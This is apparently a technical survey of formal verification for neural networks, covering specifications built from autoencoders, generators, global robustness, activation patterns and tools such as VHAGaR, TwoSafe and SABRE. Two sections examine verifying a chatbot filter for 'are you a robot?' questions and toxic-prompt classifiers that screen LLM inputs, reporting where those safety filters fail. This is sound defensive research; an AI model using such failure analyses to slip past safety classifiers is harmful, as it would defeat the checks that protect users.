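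To guard against this, one can run g on a few real signs before accepting such a proof and see whether it recognises them. The experiment doesn't settle the stop-sign example either, because Xie and colleagues used the first ten of the 43 classes, which in the usual numbering are nine signs about speed limits and a no-passing sign.

They also used a second network, an autoencoder, to recognise ordinary data in general. It is trained to compress an input and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on digits should reconstruct digits well and other images badly, so the set consists of all inputs whose reconstruction differs from the input by at most ε in every pixel. They required f to be confident whenever it labels such an input. The verifier refuted this on the digits as well, for every ε from 0.05 to 0.14.

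The counterexamples were better, however. Without the condition on the autoencoder, Xie and colleagues got mostly noise from the verifier, and none of the counterexamples looked close to a real digit. With the condition, the two counterexamples they print do resemble digits. Two examples are weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because the condition requires every counterexample to lie within ε of something the autoencoder can output.

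*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* shows how a second network can lose its independence from the classifier it is used to check. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to judge whether an image shows wheels or wings. A typical specification is that if ResNet18 outputs "truck", the image must match "wheels" better than "wings". To keep the queries small, the verifier uses a linear map, learned from training images, to estimate CLIP's numbers from ResNet18's 512 numbers instead of running CLIP on the picture. The map is fairly accurate, accounting for about 79% of the variation on test images.

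But a second classifier that works from the first network's values can repeat its mistakes. In one example, CLIP correctly recognises an airplane that ResNet18 labels "ship". When CLIP's classifier gets ResNet18's converted values instead of the picture, it also outputs "ship".

### Pictures from a generator

A renderer can define a set without recognising its members, and so can a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image. If G is the generator and Z a box of allowed values for z, the specification becomes

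for every z in Z: f(G(z)) ≠ "speed limit"

The verifier treats G and f as one deeper network with only a few inputs. *Generate and Verify* (2020) does this with a generator that has meaningful inputs. The generator produces 16 × 16 pixel images, and a second network computes a single number from each. The verifier covers infinitely many images at once, whereas earlier work with generators tested a finite sample.

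*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the idea to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. The generator is a GAN, a network trained against a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's state and a few numbers that account for other variation between pictures. This allowed methods designed for controllers with a handful of inputs to work on a controller that takes camera images as input. The guarantee covers only runway images that the generator can produce.

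The paper measures what the generator leaves out by taking each training image and finding the closest image the generator can produce. A small example shows what such a measure can and cannot detect. Take a generator with one input t between 0 and 1 and

G(t) = (0.5 + 0.45t, 0.1 + 0.5t)

This generator draws the line segment from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.95, 0.6), two of the known members from the earlier example. On the segment, x1 − x2 = 0.4 − 0.05t, which is never below 0.35, so the segment avoids the bad corner of the box and the network never outputs B. But the generator misses the third known member, (0.7, 0.35), by about 0.02, and it misses (1, 0), also a member, by 0.44. The measure reveals only the smaller gap, because (1, 0) isn't in the training data.

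Some methods cover only very thin sets of inputs so that they run faster. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) verifies properties along line segments in the generator's input space. The images generated along a segment change gradually from one picture into another. This can show that a classifier handles one transformation, but it leaves out nearly every other picture of the class.

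A generator can also produce pictures that don't resemble anything real, so counterexamples may still be meaningless, but they are easier to judge than noise. When the generator's inputs have a meaning, the counterexample comes with a description of the scene that caused it.

### Recognising the question "are you a robot?"

Text adds a difficulty, because two sentences can't differ by a tiny amount the way two images can differ by a shade of grey. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) worked on a filter for chatbots. New laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine when someone asks, so the filter has to recognise every form of the question, from "Are you a robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?"

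A language model, called the encoder, first turns a sentence into a list of numbers, its embedding. A small classifier then decides from the embedding whether the sentence is a robot question. The verifier checks only the classifier, on boxes in the space of embeddings. Most points in such a box are not the embedding of any sentence, and there is no way to turn a point back into text.

Casadio and colleagues had 3,400 robot questions, including 680 ambiguous ones that they included as a precaution. To see how much the boxes leave out, they made 144,500 altered versions with typing errors, missing words, different verb tenses and similar changes. In the table, a box counts as proved if a verifier showed that the classifier recognises every point in it as a robot question. ERAN is an approximate verifier and Marabou is an exact one.

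| Boxes | Altered questions inside a box | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box around all questions, cut back to exclude other sentences | 50.91% | 0% | – |
| Radius 0.05 around each question | 38.47% | 0% | 1.79% |
| Radius 0.005 around each question | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
| Around each question and versions of it with changed words | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |

Boxes small enough to prove contain almost no new questions. The 3,400 smallest hold 2,821 altered questions in total, an average of less than one each. On its own, the 88.67% figure therefore makes the filter look closer to finished than it is.

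The boxes in the last row follow the meaning of the question more closely, and they do better on both measures than boxes of radius 0.05, which have a similar volume. Training the classifier on the hardest points inside such boxes raised the share that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12%. The 47.67% is probably too high, however, because the test sentences include the same kinds of word changes that Casadio and colleagues used to draw the boxes, so some are likely to be identical to the sentences used to draw them.

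They also measured the opposite failure, using boxes drawn around a wider range of rewordings, including some written by a chatbot. For the best classifier, Marabou proved 21.89% of the boxes. Of 40,270 altered sentences that were not robot questions, 101 fell inside a proved box, among them "You a chump", made from "Are you a chump?" The proof guarantees that the classifier wrongly takes each of these 101 for a robot question. Casadio and colleagues accept this because a chatbot breaks no law if it sometimes says it is one without being asked. On a second dataset of medical questions, none of 12,709 altered non-medical sentences fell inside a proved box.

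For the same classifier, they report that the proved boxes contain 21.65% of the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the altered medical ones. These figures are little guide to how many new questions the boxes would contain, because the altered sentences are probably the ones used to build the boxes. The medical data has 989 boxes, each built from 16 alterations, which makes 15,824 alterations, close to the 15,530 altered sentences in the data. This would explain why the percentages are close to the shares of boxes that were proved, 21.89% for the robot data and 73.47% for the medical data.

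The rewordings are not always faithful either. Two people checked a sample of the chatbot's rewordings of robot questions. One judged that only 78% should keep the same label, and the other judged that only 70% should. A box drawn around a wrong rewording includes sentences it shouldn't, even if the encoder works perfectly.

### Harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, applied the same approach to classifiers that screen prompts to large language models. They trained three such classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each and drew tilted boxes around the values just before the last layer. That layer computes one weighted sum and squeezes it into a score between 0 and 1, so the lowest score in a box is always at a corner. A formula gives that corner directly, so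 no solver is needed, even for the eight-billion-parameter model.

Every configuration they tried had a counterexample. The boxes also described harmful text poorly. In a test with 100 new harmful prompts, the single box for Llama contained only 23, although the classifier recognised all 100. GPT-2's box contained 83, but its precision was 56%, so it also contained 44 or about 65 of the 100 harmless test prompts, depending on how one reads their definition of precision. A proof for that box would have shown that GPT-2 flags all of those harmless prompts as harmful.

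As with the robot questions, nobody can turn the counterexamples back into text. Kezins and colleagues argue that the counterexamples still reflect real failures, because some of the prompts used to draw the boxes scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. They are right, but this also means that running the classifier on those prompts would have revealed the problem without verification.

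A tighter shape would not change much, because a weighted sum over the smallest convex shape around a set of points is always lowest at one of those points. Proving the property for that shape therefore amounts to testing the prompts one by one. A looser shape, such as a box, adds only combinations of values that no prompt in the data has produced. To show more than testing does, a verifier would have to include earlier layers of the model, which Kezins and colleagues leave as an open problem.

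They also replaced the boxes with probability distributions fitted to the harmful prompts and computed how much of each distribution the classifier flags, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures depend on how well the distributions fit the prompts. The fit seems poor for BERT, since it flagged 86 of 100 harmful test prompts at the same threshold.

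## Prohibitions that compare two inputs

An engineer who can't define what a stop sign looks like can still require the network to treat similar images alike. Global robustness is the requirement that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same label, wherever in the input space they lie:

for all x, y with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε: label(x) = label(y)

Local robustness fixes x and lets only y vary. This prohibition lets both vary, so a proof would also cover inputs that nobody has collected. However, no useful classifier satisfies it.

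### Why the plain version always fails

If two inputs have different labels, we can go from one to the other in steps, each no longer than ε. At least one step must change the label, because otherwise both inputs would have the same one. The two ends of that step are a counterexample. The argument applies to every classifier with more than one label, continuous or not, as long as the input space is connected (all in one piece), as the set of all possible images is.

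In the small network, the boundary between A and C passes through (0.8, 0.6). The input (0.8, 0.599) has scores A = 0.402 and C = 0.399, and (0.8, 0.601) has A = 0.398 and C = 0.401. For any smaller ε, there is a closer pair of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. Training can move the boundary but can't remove it, so a workable requirement has to make an exception for inputs near it.

### Four requirements that a classifier can meet

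One option is to exempt inputs on which the network is unsure. Its confidence, conf(x), is the largest of the probabilities that the softmax formula gives. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues proposed this version in 2024, with a threshold τ:

for all x, y with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε: if conf(x) > τ, then label(x) = label(y)

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call this version asymmetric and add a weaker, symmetric one, which applies only if conf(x) and conf(y) are both above τ. Suppose a network labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60%. With a threshold of 80%, this violates the asymmetric version but not the symmetric one. They argue that the change of label is harmless if the system rejects answers below 80%.

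That argument covers only half of the cases. The original image might instead be labelled "dog" with 60% confidence and the altered copy "cat" with 95%. The symmetric version allows this too, even though the system would now accept a wrong answer instead of referring the image to a person. The asymmetric version forbids it, because either image in the pair can be x.

A second option is an extra label for "don't know", which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) restates the requirement: for any two inputs within ε of each other, either at least one gets "don't know" or both get the same label. The regions of two ordinary labels must therefore be separated by a strip of "don't know" too wide to cross in one step of length ε. The symmetric confidence version has the same structure, with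 low confidence in place of the extra label. A network that always outputs "don't know" meets the requirement, so a proof is useful only alongside a count of how often the network outputs an ordinary label.

The third option drops labels and limits how far the scores can move:

for all x, y with ‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε: ‖F(x) − F(y)‖∞ ≤ δ

The scores of a ReLU network change gradually, so a bound on their change can hold even across decision boundaries. The bound also constrains labels indirectly. If no score changes by more than δ, the gap between two scores shrinks by at most 2δ, so a class that leads all others by more than 2δ keeps the label. In the small network with ε = 0.1, the difference x1 − x2 changes by at most 0.2, so A and B each change by at most 0.4 and C by at most 0.2. Therefore δ = 0.4, and a class that leads all others by more than 0.8 keeps the label.

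In fact a lead of 0.4 is enough, and finding this smallest safe lead is the fourth option. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, define the lead of class i as its score minus the highest score of any other class:

leadᵢ(x) = F(x)ᵢ − max over k ≠ i of F(x)ₖ

For a class i, a forbidden target j and a permitted kind of change, they look for the smallest δ such that

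for every x and every permitted change of x into y: if leadᵢ(x) ≥ δ, then label(y) ≠ j

This is the global form of a forbidden misclassification, except that i is the label the network gives to x, which may be wrong.

### Two copies of the same network

A single input can refute an ordinary specification, but refuting any of the four requirements takes a pair of inputs. For example, an input labelled C is a problem only if it has a close neighbour with a large lead for A. Computer scientists call such requirements, which relate several runs of a program, hyperproperties. Verifiers search for one input to one network, so Boetius and Leue build a larger network in which a single input represents a pair.

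Suppose we want to know whether changing x1 and x2 by up to 0.1 each can turn label A into label C when A leads by δ. The combined network has four inputs: x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, and the changes t1 and t2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Its first part outputs x and y = x + t, cut back to the unit square. Two copies of the small network compute the scores for x and for y. The last part computes one number:

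s = max( δ − lead_A(x), max(A(y), B(y)) − C(y) )

The number s is negative only if A leads by more than δ at x and C wins at y. ReLU neurons can compute the maximum, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. So the question about pairs becomes an ordinary specification for one network, that s is never negative on the box of permitted inputs.

The specification fails for δ = 0.3. At x = (0.9, 0.52), the scores are A = 0.76 and C = 0.42, so A leads by 0.34. With t = (−0.1, 0.1) we get y = (0.8, 0.62), where A = 0.36 and C = 0.42, so s = −0.04.

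The prohibition holds for δ = 0.4. If A has the highest score at x, its lead is at most 2(x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = x1 − 3·x2 + 1. If C wins at y, then h3 is on at y, and C(y) > A(y) gives y1 − 3·y2 + 1 < 0. Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that the lead at x is less than (x1 − y1) + 3(y2 − x2), which is at most 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4.

Boetius and Leue prove that this translation is exact for any requirement whose input pairs and success condition can be written as small networks. This includes all the versions above that use only scores and labels, and the question of whether two inputs with different activation patterns can get identical scores. They ran no experiments. The query's size makes it difficult to solve, because every neuron appears twice and n neurons therefore have up to 4ⁿ combinations of on and off instead of 2ⁿ.

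### Computing the smallest safe lead

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, computes the fourth requirement's δ for a chosen pair of classes. It looks for the input x with the largest lead among all those that a permitted change turns into the target class. The smallest safe lead exceeds that maximum by the computer's rounding precision.

The tool writes the two copies as a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a neuron with total t, output z, and known bounds l ≤ t ≤ u, the constraints are

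z ≥ 0,  z ≥ t,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force z = t if a = 1 and z = 0 if a = 0, so a indicates whether the neuron is on. A commercial solver, Gurobi, then tightens an upper and a lower bound on the largest lead until they meet. The user can stop the solver early and still have an interval that contains the true value.

This is too slow on its own, so VHAGaR speeds up the solver in two ways. The first uses relations between the copies. If the permitted change blackens one pixel, a first-layer neuron that doesn't read that pixel has the same value in both copies, so one on/off variable can serve both. A neuron with a positive weight on the pixel can only decrease in value, so one that was off before the change stays off. The tool carries such relations forward through the layers and solves small extra optimisation problems to find more.

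An attack that doesn't start from a given image also helps the solver. The tool picks up to 10,000 starting inputs from the dataset and from random noise, with leads ranging from small to large. Gradient steps then adjust the inputs and the changes together to make the lead as large as possible while the changed version still gets the target label. The largest lead found is a valid lower bound. If a neuron has the same on or off state for more than 95% of the successful inputs, the solver gets that state as a first guess, which affects only its speed.

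On a digit classifier with 540 neurons, the two bounds met within 72 seconds. Without the extra help, a large gap remained between them after ten minutes.

The main experiments ran the solver for up to three hours on six networks, with 20 to 2,077 neurons, that classify digits, clothing or small colour photographs. The permitted changes included slight changes to every pixel, changes in brightness or contrast, shifts, rotation by a fixed angle, and black or altered squares. VHAGaR's final gap between the bounds averaged 1.9, against 154.7 for the verifier Marabou, which had to test one value of δ at a time. VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster than Marabou and 78.6 times faster than its own mixed-integer program without the extra help. Scores have no fixed scale, so a gap of 1.9 may be small for one network and large for another.

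One prohibition was that a 2 must not become a 3 when a black square of 3 × 3 pixels covers the centre of the image. VHAGaR found the exact smallest safe lead, while the program without extra help left a gap of 10.1 and Marabou left one of 86.6. Estimates from sampled images were about a third of the true value, so anyone relying on them would have believed that twos were safe at leads where a counterexample exists.

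However, that counterexample may not look like a 2. VHAGaR searches all possible images, including noise, so the smallest safe lead among real digits could be lower. The result is conservative, but it covers few real twos if few of them reach the required lead.

The answer can differ a lot between targets, which is why it is computed pair by pair. Suppose the only permitted change to the small network's input is to brighten x1 and x2 by the same amount, up to 0.1, with values above 1 cut back to 1. Brightening never makes x2 larger than x1 if it wasn't before, so an input labelled A can't become B, however small its lead over B. It can become C if its lead over C is below 0.3. For example, (1, 0.57) leads C by 0.29 and turns into (1, 0.67), where C wins by 0.01.

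### What verifiers can prove now

In 2017, Katz and colleagues found that the verifiers of the time could not verify global robustness. Part of the difficulty is that bounding the two copies separately gives only a loose bound on the difference between them. On the whole unit square, A's score lies between 0 and 2 in each copy, so separate bounds allow a difference of 2. But x1 − x2 can change by only 0.2 when ε = 0.1, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so A's score changes by at most 0.4. Two verifiers from 2026 track such differences through every layer.

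TwoSafe, the tool of Athavale and colleagues, checks the two confidence versions. It represents sets of inputs as zonotopes, shapes given by a centre and a list of directions, each with a coefficient between −1 and 1. For an input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the pair is

x = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·b,  y = 0.5 + 0.45·a + 0.05·c

The coefficient a moves both inputs together, while b and c can separate them by at most 0.1. This describes exactly the permitted pairs. The tool passes three zonotopes through the layers, one for x, one for y and one for their difference, and approximates any ReLU that could be either on or off.

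For each pair of labels, a linear program then checks whether the final shapes allow a violation. Softmax is not linear, so instead of requiring a confidence above τ, the program requires a lead above ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which that confidence implies. If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem and tries again. Cutting the range of an input would lose the pairs with one member on each side of the cut, so the tool cuts the range of a coefficient, which produces slightly overlapping pieces.

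The table lists the lowest confidence threshold that TwoSafe could prove among those tried, with a limit of two hours:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Asymmetric version | Symmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who passes the bar exam | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
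| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

The activity network was easier to check than ACAS Xu, even though it has far more inputs and more neurons. Its developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which often makes verification easier. At ε = 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric version in 11 seconds.

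The 2024 tool for the same property handled only the bar-exam network. It ran out of memory on the activity network, and on the other two it timed out or returned false counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues write that global verifiers had until then been limited to tens of neurons, which is true of tools for softmax confidence but not of VHAGaR. In 2024, VHAGaR had already computed bounds for networks of up to 2,077 neurons, using leads instead of probabilities and handling one class at a time.

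The ACAS Xu result is weaker than it looks in the table. The proof covers a box in which the ranges of the distance and both speeds are at most 8% as wide as those of the two angles, on the normalised scale. In a quick check, Athavale and colleagues also found no input in that box that reaches the confidence thresholds. If there is none, the property holds trivially and gives no protection.

The other tool, SABRE, checks the third requirement, a limit on how far one score can move. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), SABRE splits on whether a neuron's total is larger for x or for y, instead of on whether the neuron is on or off. If the total is larger for x by d, then the neuron's output is larger for x by between 0 and d. Without the split, linear bounds have to cover both cases, along with many pairs of total and output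 differences that can't occur.

Fukuda and colleagues tested this on 817 problems. They first ran RaVeN, an approximate verifier that tracks differences but never splits, and then tried to solve the remaining problems by splitting. The table gives the total number solved, including those that RaVeN solved alone:

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | RaVeN alone | With on/off splits | With SABRE |
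|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 min | 42 | 54 | 109 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 min | 31 | 54 | 85 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 min | 23 | 29 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 30 min to 2 h | 10 | 38 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 30 min to 2 h | 9 | 33 | 42 |

SABRE solved 319 problems in total, against 208 with on/off splits. On CIFAR-10 it did worse for the smallest distance between x and y, 1/256, and better for the largest, 3/256. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-10 network has more neurons that could be on or off, so each split helps less. SABRE's bounds remain approximate even after every possible split, so, unlike ordinary branch and bound, it can't solve every problem even with unlimited time.

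These networks are much larger than TwoSafe's, but for images the word "global" is misleading. Both x and y must lie in a box around one chosen image, with a radius of at most 12/256 (about 0.047), which is within the range used in local robustness benchmarks. A proof therefore shows only that one score is stable for pairs of inputs near that image. For properties that cover all inputs, it still seems true, as Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) wrote in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, that global verifiers can't handle networks as large as local ones can, so developers estimate global robustness by checking many test images one at a time.

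### What a confidence threshold leaves unprotected

A proof of the asymmetric version is useful after the network is deployed. The system runs the network once on each new input and checks the confidence. If the confidence is above τ, no change of up to ε can alter the label, and any attacker who had already changed the input by at most ε didn't alter it either. The verifier doesn't have to run again.

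Inputs below the threshold get no such guarantee, and there may be many of them. The small network satisfies the asymmetric version for ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.6, because a confidence above 0.6 implies a lead above ln 1.5, about 0.405, and a change of 0.1 reduces a lead by at most 0.4. But the confidence for C peaks at 0.58, at (1, 1), so the guarantee covers no input with label C. The confidence for A or B exceeds 0.6 only where x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.549, a region that makes up at most about a fifth of the square. With τ = 0.8 the property still holds, but no input qualifies, because the highest confidence is 0.79.

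The threshold also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the small network's scores by 5 changes no label but raises the highest confidence from 79% to 99.99%. Dividing the scores by a large enough number lowers every confidence below the threshold, so any classifier can pass the test without becoming more robust. A proof should therefore come with the share of real test inputs whose confidence exceeds τ. The smallest safe lead has the same weakness because it scales with the scores.

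All four requirements compare the network's outputs only with each other, not with the true labels, so a network that labels every stop sign "speed limit" with 99% confidence can satisfy any of them. For someone who wants to forbid a particular confusion, these confident mistakes are the larger gap. Any conclusion about stop signs requires a photograph that a person has identified as a stop sign and that the network labels correctly with enough confidence. The proof then extends the correct label to every image within ε of that photograph. In TwoSafe's experiments on networks with more than seven neurons, ε was never larger than 0.01.

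## Activation patterns as a description of a class

A robustness proof covers only inputs close to a given input, but two pictures of the same thing can differ in almost every pixel. Geng and colleagues noticed that inputs of one class tend to switch the same neurons on and off, even when the images are far apart. In 2023 they proposed defining the set of inputs to be verified by those neurons instead of by distance.

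An activation pattern is a list of hidden neurons, each with the state it must have, on or off. Neurons not on the list can be in either state. An input follows the pattern if it puts every listed neuron in the required state, and the pattern region is the set of inputs that follow the pattern. Adding a neuron to the list can shrink the region but never enlarge it. Every input follows the empty pattern, and one input can follow many patterns.

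### Learning a pattern from examples

The pattern for a class comes from its training inputs:

1. Choose a share δ above 0.5 and at most 1.
2. Run the network on every training input of the class and count how often each hidden neuron is on.
3. List a neuron as "on" if it is on for at least a share δ of the inputs, and as "off" if it is on for at most 1 − δ of them.
4. Leave all other neurons free.

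With a δ of 0.5 or less, the same neuron could qualify as both "on" and "off".

The class used earlier to illustrate boxes had three known members, (0.5, 0.1), (0.7, 0.35) and (0.95, 0.6). All three switch h1 on and h2 off. The neuron h3 is off for the first and on for the other two. With δ = 1, the class pattern is therefore "h1 on, h2 off", and its region is the half of the square where x1 > x2. With δ = 0.6, two inputs out of three are enough, so the pattern also includes "h3 on". The region shrinks to a triangle that excludes (0.5, 0.1), even though that input was one of the three used to compute the pattern.

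The pattern for δ = 1 already describes the class better than the box around the same three points. The box leaves out the member (1, 0) and contains (0.5, 0.6), where the network outputs B. The pattern region contains every member of the class, and B's score is zero throughout, so the prohibition on B holds there.

The share δ applies to each neuron separately, so the share of inputs that follow the whole pattern may be far smaller than δ. For example, if a pattern listed 745 neurons and each independently had the wrong state for 1% of the inputs, fewer than one input in a thousand would follow the pattern. In practice the share is much higher, because many neurons have fewer exceptions and many of the exceptions come from the same unusual inputs. But the share still falls quickly as δ decreases.

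### Pattern robustness and how to check it

A class pattern is useful for verification if everything in its region gets the right label. Pattern robustness is the requirement that

for every x that follows the pattern of class i, and every class j ≠ i:  F(x)ᵢ − F(x)ⱼ > 0

This is the formula for local robustness with the pattern region in place of the box. It mentions no reference input and no radius.

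The check is easy if the pattern gives the state of every hidden neuron. The pattern then describes a single linear region, or no region if no input produces that combination of states. The region's boundaries and the scores within it are linear, so finding the lowest value of F(x)ᵢ − F(x)ⱼ there is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly even with thousands of variables. Solving one for each wrong class j shows whether the pattern is robust, which it is if every minimum is above zero.

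In the small network, the region of the full pattern "h1 on, h2 off, h3 on" is the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (1, 1), where A − C = x1 − 3·x2 + 1. A linear function on a triangle is lowest at a corner, and the values at these corners are 0, 2 and −1, so the pattern is not robust for label A. One counterexample is (1, 0.9), which gets label C. If h3 is off instead, B and C are zero and A is 2(x1 − x2), which is positive wherever h1 is on, so that pattern is robust.

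A partial pattern with k free neurons has up to 2ᵏ full versions, one for each way of setting the free neurons. Its region is the union of their linear regions. If the network has only one hidden layer, this union is convex (it has no dents or gaps), because each listed neuron adds one linear inequality. With more layers, the union can consist of separate pieces. For example, if the small network is given a second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 0.2), that neuron is on wherever x1 and x2 differ by more than 0.2. Those inputs form two separate triangles in opposite corners of the square. A single pattern can thus cover both triangles without the inputs between them, which no single box can do.

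To check a partial pattern, a verifier has to search through the cases for the free neurons, and the listed neurons shorten this search. For a neuron that must be on, Geng and colleagues remove the ReLU from the query to Marabou and require instead that the neuron's output equal its total and that the total be at least zero. The verifier then never has to split on that neuron. Even so, the pattern for the digit 1 in their main experiment lists about 745 of 1,024 neurons, which leaves about 279 free and up to 2²⁷⁹ cases, or about 10⁸⁴. A proof is possible only because bounds rule out most of these cases in bulk.

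When a pattern is not robust, or the verifier can't determine whether it is, a weaker property may still hold. The distance-bounded version requires the right label only for inputs that follow the pattern and also lie within ε of a reference input. A proof of this property for a given ε therefore doesn't establish local robustness at that radius. For example, the small network is locally robust around (0.7, 0.2) for radii below 0.25. If the inputs must also follow "h1 on, h3 off", the property holds for every radius, because the network assigns label A throughout the pattern region. At a radius of 0.3, the box still contains (0.42, 0.48), which gets label B, but the property excludes that input because it doesn't follow the pattern.

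### A proof for the digit 1

For handwritten digits, Geng and colleagues used a fully connected network from the 2021 verification competition with four layers of 256 neurons. They learned a pattern for each digit at four values of δ and counted how many of the 10,000 test images follow it. The totals over all ten digits are:

| δ | Images that follow the pattern of their own digit | Cases of an image following another digit's pattern |
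|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 |

A high δ leaves many neurons free, so nearly every image follows the pattern of its own class, but some images follow the pattern of another class. Lowering δ too far excludes these wrong images but also most of the right ones. Most of the proofs use δ = 0.99 because errors are rare at that value and most images still follow the pattern of their class.

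They then took one image of a 1 and used Marabou to check, for each wrong digit, whether that digit could outscore 1. The time limit was ten minutes.

| Inputs considered | Digits ruled out | Digits with a counterexample | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.2 of the image | None | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Within 0.2, following the pattern for δ = 1 | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Within 0.2, following the pattern for δ = 0.99 | All nine | None | None |
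| Any image that follows the pattern for δ = 0.99 | All nine | None | None |

The last row is the main result. The published paper gives its radius as 1, and the preprint gives no radius. The two are equivalent for images, because no pixel can differ by more than 1 between two images. So every possible image that follows the pattern is labeled as the digit 1, including images that look like noise. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, and no image of another digit follows it. By comparison, robustness proofs around training images covered no test images.

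The abstract rounds this coverage to "84% of the data on MNIST", but that figure is only for the digit 1, the highest of the ten. The lowest is 71%, for the digit 8, and the average over all test images is 78%. More importantly, Geng and colleagues report the proof over all images only for the digit 1, so the 959 images backed by a proof are 9.6% of the test set.

The other patterns may not be robust, and the one for the digit 9 is not. In another experiment, Marabou found an image that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99 and is within 0.3 of a test image, but its score for 4 is at least as high as its score for 9. Any counterexample to the distance-bounded version is also a counterexample to pattern robustness, because it follows the same pattern.

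### Proofs with a distance limit

That experiment used seven images from the competition for which local robustness fails. Six were tested on the same network and one on a larger network with six layers. With the patterns for δ = 0.99, Marabou proved the distance-bounded version for all seven at a radius of 0.05 and for six at 0.3. The exception at 0.3 was the image of a 9 with the counterexample, for which Marabou ruled out three wrong digits and timed out on five. With the patterns for δ = 1 at a radius of 0.05, Marabou completed the proof for only one image, and every query for the larger network timed out.

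Geng and colleagues also tried seven CIFAR-10 photographs on a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs. As in the competition benchmark, they asked only whether the class numbered one higher could outscore the right one, and allowed 30 minutes. No pattern exists here at δ = 1. The table gives the number of photographs, out of seven, with a proof:

| Radius | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
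| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper describes the last row as a verifiable radius ten times larger than before. The comparison is misleading because the pattern removes the counterexamples from the set before the verifier looks for them. The value of the result depends on how much else the pattern removes, but the paper doesn't report coverage for CIFAR-10. On the digits, only 8% of test images followed their pattern at δ = 0.90.

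The definition requires the reference photograph only to have the right label, not to follow the pattern. If it doesn't follow the pattern, a proof doesn't cover the photograph itself. The set might even be empty, in which case the property holds trivially. The proof for the digit 1 doesn't have this problem, since 959 test images lie in the region.

### Removing neurons the proof doesn't need

A class pattern lists every neuron on which the training inputs agree, whether or not it affects the label. Neurons with no effect needlessly shrink the region the pattern covers. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a minimal pattern, one that is robust but would stop being robust if any neuron were removed.

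The basic method, Coarsen, starts from the class pattern and removes one neuron at a time from the list, calling the verifier after each removal to check whether the shorter pattern is still robust. If it isn't, Coarsen puts the neuron back. One pass is enough, because a neuron that is necessary for the proof now will still be necessary later, when the list is shorter and the region larger.

Starting from "h1 on, h2 off, h3 off" in the small network, Coarsen first tries dropping the condition on h1. The pattern would then include inputs such as (0.3, 0.3), where all scores are zero and there is no label, so Coarsen keeps the condition. It can drop the condition on h2, because h2 is always off when h1 is on. It keeps the condition on h3, because the pattern would otherwise include (1, 0.9), which gets label C. The minimal pattern is "h1 on, h3 off". It covers the same region as the original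 pattern, so removing conditions doesn't always enlarge the region.

In a real network the gain can be large. The table gives the results for the digit 0 on the same four-layer network, along with two faster methods:

| Method | Neurons listed | Calls to the verifier | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.51% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.78% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.01% |
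| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.32% |

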